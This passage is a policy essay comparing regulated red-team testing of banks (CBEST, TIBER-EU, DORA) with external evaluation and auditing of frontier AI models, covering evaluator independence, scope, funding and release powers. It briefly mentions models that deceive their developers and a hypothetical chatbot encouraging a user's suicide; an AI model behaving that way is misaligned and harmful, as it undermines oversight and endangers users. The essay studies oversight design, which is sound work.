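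That objection would still apply even if METR bought its own tokens and none of its staff knew anyone at Anthropic. A contract could address part of it. Calder, for example, could promise its evaluator access for two years and agree to explain its reasons publicly if it ended the arrangement early or cancelled a planned check. It could also let a reader with no commercial stake see the unredacted report and state whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

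## Tests arranged or required by public authorities

Calder, the fictional AI developer, could promise its evaluator two years of access, but nobody can currently make it do so. A public authority could impose such terms on every developer. Financial regulators already impose similar terms on banks through threat-led tests, which imitate known attackers on live systems. They do so because a large bank's own interest in a thorough test may be too weak, since much of the damage from its failure would fall on people who had no say in how well it tested its systems. The same reason applies to AI.

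### The rules for banks

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A regulator can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself.

TIBER-EU, described in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is a common EU method that national authorities may choose to adopt. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU law that has applied since January 2025 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). Firms can use TIBER-EU as a handbook for complying with DORA, but only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding (ECB, 2025).

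The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains those standards. It covers banks that are important to the whole financial system, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years, and the largest exchanges and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm if its size or risks don't justify a test. The others must be tested at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, and the ECB is responsible for the tests at the most significant banks.

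### Choosing what to attack

In CBEST, the regulator chooses which business services the testers will target. These are services whose disruption could destabilise the financial system or seriously harm clients. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the firm then proposes the computer systems that support each service and explains its choice. The regulator and the firm agree on what the testers should try to do to each system, such as stealing or altering its data or taking it offline.

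Under DORA, the firm first selects the functions to test, using criteria that include their importance to the financial sector. Its management and the authority must both approve the scope. The ECB accepts that a very large firm may have to leave some functions out, but the firm must give its reasons in the scope document. Each system in scope has at least one "flag", a specific goal that the testers try to reach.

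The British approach makes it harder for a firm to steer testers away from a weak service. In both systems, though, the authority depends partly on the firm to explain which computers matter, since outsiders rarely know.

### Who supplies the threat intelligence

Before the attack, a specialist provider studies the firm as a criminal or hostile state would. It looks for exposed servers, leaked documents and other useful information, and identifies attackers with a plausible reason to target the firm. It then writes scenarios describing each attacker's goals and methods. CBEST allows about ten weeks for this phase.

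The provider always comes from outside the firm. Under the EU rules, the provider proposes scenarios, the firm selects at least three, and the authority approves the provider's report. No more than one scenario may be based on a speculative future threat instead of evidence about real attackers.

That limit keeps the tests realistic, but it would cause problems in testing frontier models. Cyber tests can imitate many real intruders, but few people have tried to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and there is no comparable history of incidents to study for models that deceive their developers. An authority that copied the rule exactly would exclude some of the harms that people most want tested.

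### Who may carry out the test

The Bank of England accredits the firms that may supply intelligence for CBEST tests or carry them out. These firms must also belong to CREST and employ people who hold its specialist certificates.

The European Commission sets minimum experience for testers rather than requiring a particular accreditation. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. The testers must supply five references from earlier work and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire testers who don't meet these requirements if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk. The authority checks the evidence before the firm signs a contract and can reject the firm's choice of testers.

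CBEST testers always come from an independent company. DORA lets some firms use their own staff with the authority's approval, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so it doesn't meet that requirement. According to the ECB, significant banks may not use internal testers.

The ECB worries mainly that internal testers know more than a real attacker would, because they are used to the firm's systems and know what its defenders can detect. A developer's own red team has a similar problem, since it may know exactly which filters protect a model and may have stopped questioning the assumptions behind them.

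### How the attack proceeds

A small control team manages the test, and almost nobody else at the firm knows about it. Everyone involved uses a code name for the firm. The security staff don't know about the test because it also measures whether they notice the attack and respond well.

Under the EU rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report to the control team and the authority every week. The control team's leader can suspend the test if it risks damaging data or disrupting important services. Under DORA (reprinted in Springlex, 2022), the firm remains fully responsible for the test's impact.

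Real attackers may have months or years, so a tester who gets stuck can receive a "leg-up". The control team might give the tester access to an internal network so that the test can continue past the outer defences. In the EU, the authority must agree to this, and the final report lists the help given. Switching off a model's safeguards in a separate test serves much the same purpose, since it also shows what could happen if one barrier failed. Either step would mislead readers if the report didn't mention it.

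At the end of a CBEST test, the testers give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. A similar opinion would be useful in reports on frontier models, because an evaluator who stopped after 20 business days usually has some idea which attacks looked promising, even if none had worked yet.

### Who sees the report and what the authority attests

In the EU, the testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The security staff, who have now learned about the test, write their own account of what they noticed. Both teams then go through the attack together. The firm sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the root cause of each problem and name the people or departments responsible for fixing it.

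CBEST gives the regulator broad access to the findings. The standard contract clauses let the regulator ask for drafts as well as final reports, so a firm would have trouble softening the text unnoticed. The testers also assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks, and the firm can't vet that assessment before the regulator sees it. The regulator doesn't receive staff names or technical details, such as server addresses, that would help a criminal.

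The public doesn't see reports on individual firms. Regulators combine the findings from several tests and publish the common weaknesses, as in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025). This secrecy is easier to defend than an AI developer's secrecy, because a public authority has read the report and can act on it.

Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. At the end of an EU test, the authority issues an attestation that the firm conducted the test properly, which lets authorities in other countries accept the result. According to the ECB, the attestation should include how long the attack lasted, whether the firm used internal testers, and which functions were in scope but went untested. It doesn't certify that the firm is secure, and a firm whose defenses failed badly could still receive one.

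The authority's test manager can refuse to attest a test if, for example, someone has compromised its secrecy or quality. The firm may continue the test to learn from it, but it won't count as a TIBER-EU test.

### The bank still hires the tester

Even in these schemes, the tested firm selects its testers and signs the contract with them. The testers therefore still depend on the firm, though financial regulators have made that dependence harder to exploit. The Gujarat experiment tackled the same kind of dependence through random assignment and central payment.

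CBEST requires each side to report misconduct by the other. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of excluding vulnerable systems, warning its security staff, altering the report or pressing for a positive result. The firm must report testers to CREST if they manipulate the process. Testers may lose future work from a client they report, but if they stay quiet they risk losing the accreditation that every CBEST client requires.

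Supervision can discourage honest testing, because a firm that fears punishment for the results may try to narrow the test. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test. CBEST's regulatory teams include supervisors, which probably makes it easier to enforce repairs but gives a bank more reason to fear the findings. The Bank of England says supervisors then track the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer.

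### The rules for frontier models

Nothing comparable exists yet for frontier models. The closest is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A public document therefore determines some of what is tested. The code also requires qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody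 suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but developers could come to rely on it routinely. A developer that offers little time, poor access and strict confidentiality terms may find no good evaluator willing to do the work. Under DORA, by contrast, a bank that can't find testers with the required experience must still run the test, and the authority examines how the bank plans to make up for the shortfall.

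Signatories give the EU's AI Office the outside evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality duties. Unlike an authority under DORA, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the evaluator or the scope beforehand. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can try to show compliance in another way.

American rules are weaker on outside testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far third parties were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Only the Illinois law requires developers to commission independent audits.

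| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Outside testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA, for financial firms | In force | Outside testers at least every third test, and always for significant banks |
| EU code of practice | In use, but signing is voluntary | An outside evaluation for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but developers disclose how far they used it |
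| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much like California |
| Illinois law | Audits due from January 2028 | Independent audits, with auditors whom the developer chooses |
| White House accord | Companies' pledge of 29 September 2026 | Outside auditors or evaluators, with no definition of independence |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Checks by independent verification organisations |

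The draft Great American AI Act would use private verifiers. Supporters of this approach generally want the government to license the verifiers and set the goals, and the verifiers to decide how to check developers. The verifiers' independence would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether they could lose their licences for being too lenient. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

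A president can issue an executive order faster than Congress can pass a law, but an order is a poor foundation for a permanent testing regime. It can direct federal agencies, but it can impose duties on private companies only if a statute authorizes them, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Agencies' work under the order of June 2026 could end just as abruptly.

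The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release. But no rule now in force for frontier models requires a developer to get an authority's approval of the evaluator or the scope before a test begins.

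### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels because the same word can describe very different amounts of checking. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, check more for themselves, and examine the whole company rather than mainly one system.

Level 1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier models. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. It would give auditors more non-public information, so they would rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors should be able to rule out serious deception by the company.

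Suppose Calder secretly gave its evaluator a safer model than the one it planned to release. A level 1 audit might miss this, because the auditor would mostly take Calder's word for which model was which. A level 4 audit should catch it, but auditors would probably need a way to verify which model was running on Calder's servers. This helps explain why the paper calls for research and pilot projects before anyone promises level 4 audits.

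The paper also recommends that auditors look beyond the model. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety. They would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. If Calder's audit assumed a particular filter, replacing that filter would void the conclusions that depended on it, even if nobody had shown that the new one was worse.

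This goes further than a TIBER-EU attestation, which records a test that took place between two dates. It also takes more work, because someone has to monitor the assumptions. A developer that updates its models every few weeks might spend much of the year with conclusions that had partly lapsed. That would be inconvenient, but more honest than continuing to cite an old report.

### Who would audit the auditors

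To protect auditors' independence, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

Other sources of funding for audits could include a levy on all developers, public money, or the insurers that will have to cover the losses. Insurers have the best incentive of the three, since they lose money if the auditor misses something. But they care only about harms that lead to claims. Some insurers exclude AI risks altogether, according to the paper, and they have no reason to pay for audits of risks they don't cover.

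The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, and the government would approve its standards. It could punish bad work by revoking an auditor's accreditation, much as the National Cyber Security Centre can remove a CHECK team leader whose reports are inadequate.

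This would make leniency riskier for an auditor, provided the body could read the unredacted reports and repeat some of the tests. A body that checked only whether auditors had the right policies would miss subtle ways of softening a finding, such as stopping a test early. It would also need funding that didn't depend on the auditors' goodwill.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out or benefit from the audits it recommends, including Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. They know the work well, but it isn't surprising that they favour a large role for private auditors. The paper also gives reasons to doubt its model would run smoothly, including the risk that audits become a box-ticking exercise.

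### A clearinghouse to assign evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh goes further on how auditors are chosen and paid. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The developer would no longer choose its auditor, and would pay into a fund instead of paying the auditor directly.

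This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, apart from the accreditation. But part of the effect there may have come from the rechecks and the payments for accuracy, so a clearinghouse that only assigned and paid auditors might achieve much less. It could add rechecks by giving a second team the logs and a copy of the tested model.

The fund could also help new evaluators enter the market. A small firm may struggle to win its first contract because developers prefer evaluators they already know. A clearinghouse could give the firm part of a larger audit alongside an experienced team, and learn whether the firm's work was good.

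The weak point is that joining would be voluntary, so developers confident of a good result might opt in while those with something to hide kept hiring their own evaluators. Government buyers could counter this by accepting only audits arranged by the clearinghouse. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar use of public procurement, though this wouldn't influence a developer that sells mainly to consumers. Members would also have to guarantee assigned auditors access to the model, since they could otherwise block an audit by refusing it.

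### Are there enough evaluators?

All these plans need evaluators who are skilled, independent and trustworthy with secrets, and few organisations qualify. Rapid growth could fill the market with firms that produce reports without being able to find serious problems.

A rough calculation suggests that the work would not need many people. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic's research took roughly 28 person-weeks. A study of that size for each of the four risk categories in *Frontier AI Auditing*, at each of five developers, would take about 550 person-weeks, which twelve people could complete in a year by working 46 weeks each.

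The real requirement would be larger, perhaps several times larger, because METR investigated one fairly narrow question and the four categories need different experts. Still, a few dozen good people could make a substantial difference. The harder problem is that developers want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. Cooling-off periods would make this worse in the short run, since some experts would avoid auditing if it delayed a later job at a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors share expertise through subcontracting and consortia, which would help cover unusual subjects but wouldn't increase the number of experts.

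People also disagree about what the experts should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very difficult to build, and that there is no agreement on the key risks. A bank's testers know when they have reached a flag, but two competent AI evaluators can run the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, even if both are accredited.

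### Audits that protect the company

A narrow audit can be worse than none if it gives a developer a legal defence it doesn't deserve. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists legal clarity among the benefits of auditing, since companies could use an audit to show that they took reasonable care, and perhaps rely on it in court. This is fair if the audit covered the danger that later caused harm. But if Calder commissioned an audit of cyber risks and its chatbot then encouraged a user to commit suicide, the audit should not help Calder in the resulting lawsuit.

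The danger grows if the law offers a fixed reward for certification. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed giving developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Developers would have had a reason to seek the body with the easiest standards, and the bodies would have competed for their business. An authority could limit this by setting minimum standards and tying any legal protection only to the risks and model versions that the auditor examined.

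The TIBER-EU attestation is a useful model because it lists functions that were in scope but weren't tested. An AI equivalent could list the harms that the evaluator didn't examine on the same page as the conclusion. Developers would still quote the favorable parts in their advertising, but a judge or journalist could easily find the omissions.

### Stopping a release

Critics also object that a developer can release a model even after an evaluator finds a serious danger in it. No American measure in force gives an outside evaluator the power to stop the release.

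CBEST testers can't close a bank. They report to a regulator that can make the bank act, and this division seems sensible. An evaluator with a veto over a model's release would face enormous pressure, because one unfavourable report could cost the developer a lot of money. It would also have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, and elected governments have a better claim to make that judgement.

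The EU has something like this division. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. An outside evaluator's warning could therefore lead to a model's removal, although the Commission would have to act quickly after a release to prevent much of the harm.

The US government can also stop a model, as it did in June 2026 with export controls on Claude Fable 5. But it apparently lacked a quick way to judge the evidence.

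### Could governments do the testing themselves?

These proposals use accreditation, pooled fees and neutral assignment to manage a market with many buyers and sellers. Much of this may be unnecessary when there are only about five leading developers. A government could instead hire a few dozen experts and test every important model itself. It wouldn't need the developers' fees, and a law could give it access that no private evaluator can demand. Governments also know things about weapons and hostile states that they can't easily share with a private firm.

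According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, tests by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model for that purpose.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying entirely on governments because they may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. The Federation of American Scientists also argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, leaving their technical judgements more exposed to party politics. Governments also buy AI models and want their own countries' developers to succeed, so a government laboratory could have reasons to soften its findings.

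These are good reasons not to give one agency a monopoly, but they are also reasons against a federal clearinghouse. A president who could pressure a government laboratory could probably also pressure the office that assigns the auditors. Private evaluators could at least publish a disagreement, if their contracts allowed it.

A government could divide the work as CBEST does. It would choose the dangers to test, approve the evaluator, read the unredacted report and follow up on the repairs, while private teams did most of the testing. DORA requires a test manager and at least one alternate for each test, so ten officials could oversee one test at each of five developers at once. They would need enough technical skill to notice when a developer had proposed an easy target. A government that couldn't recruit ten such people probably couldn't run its own testing laboratory either.
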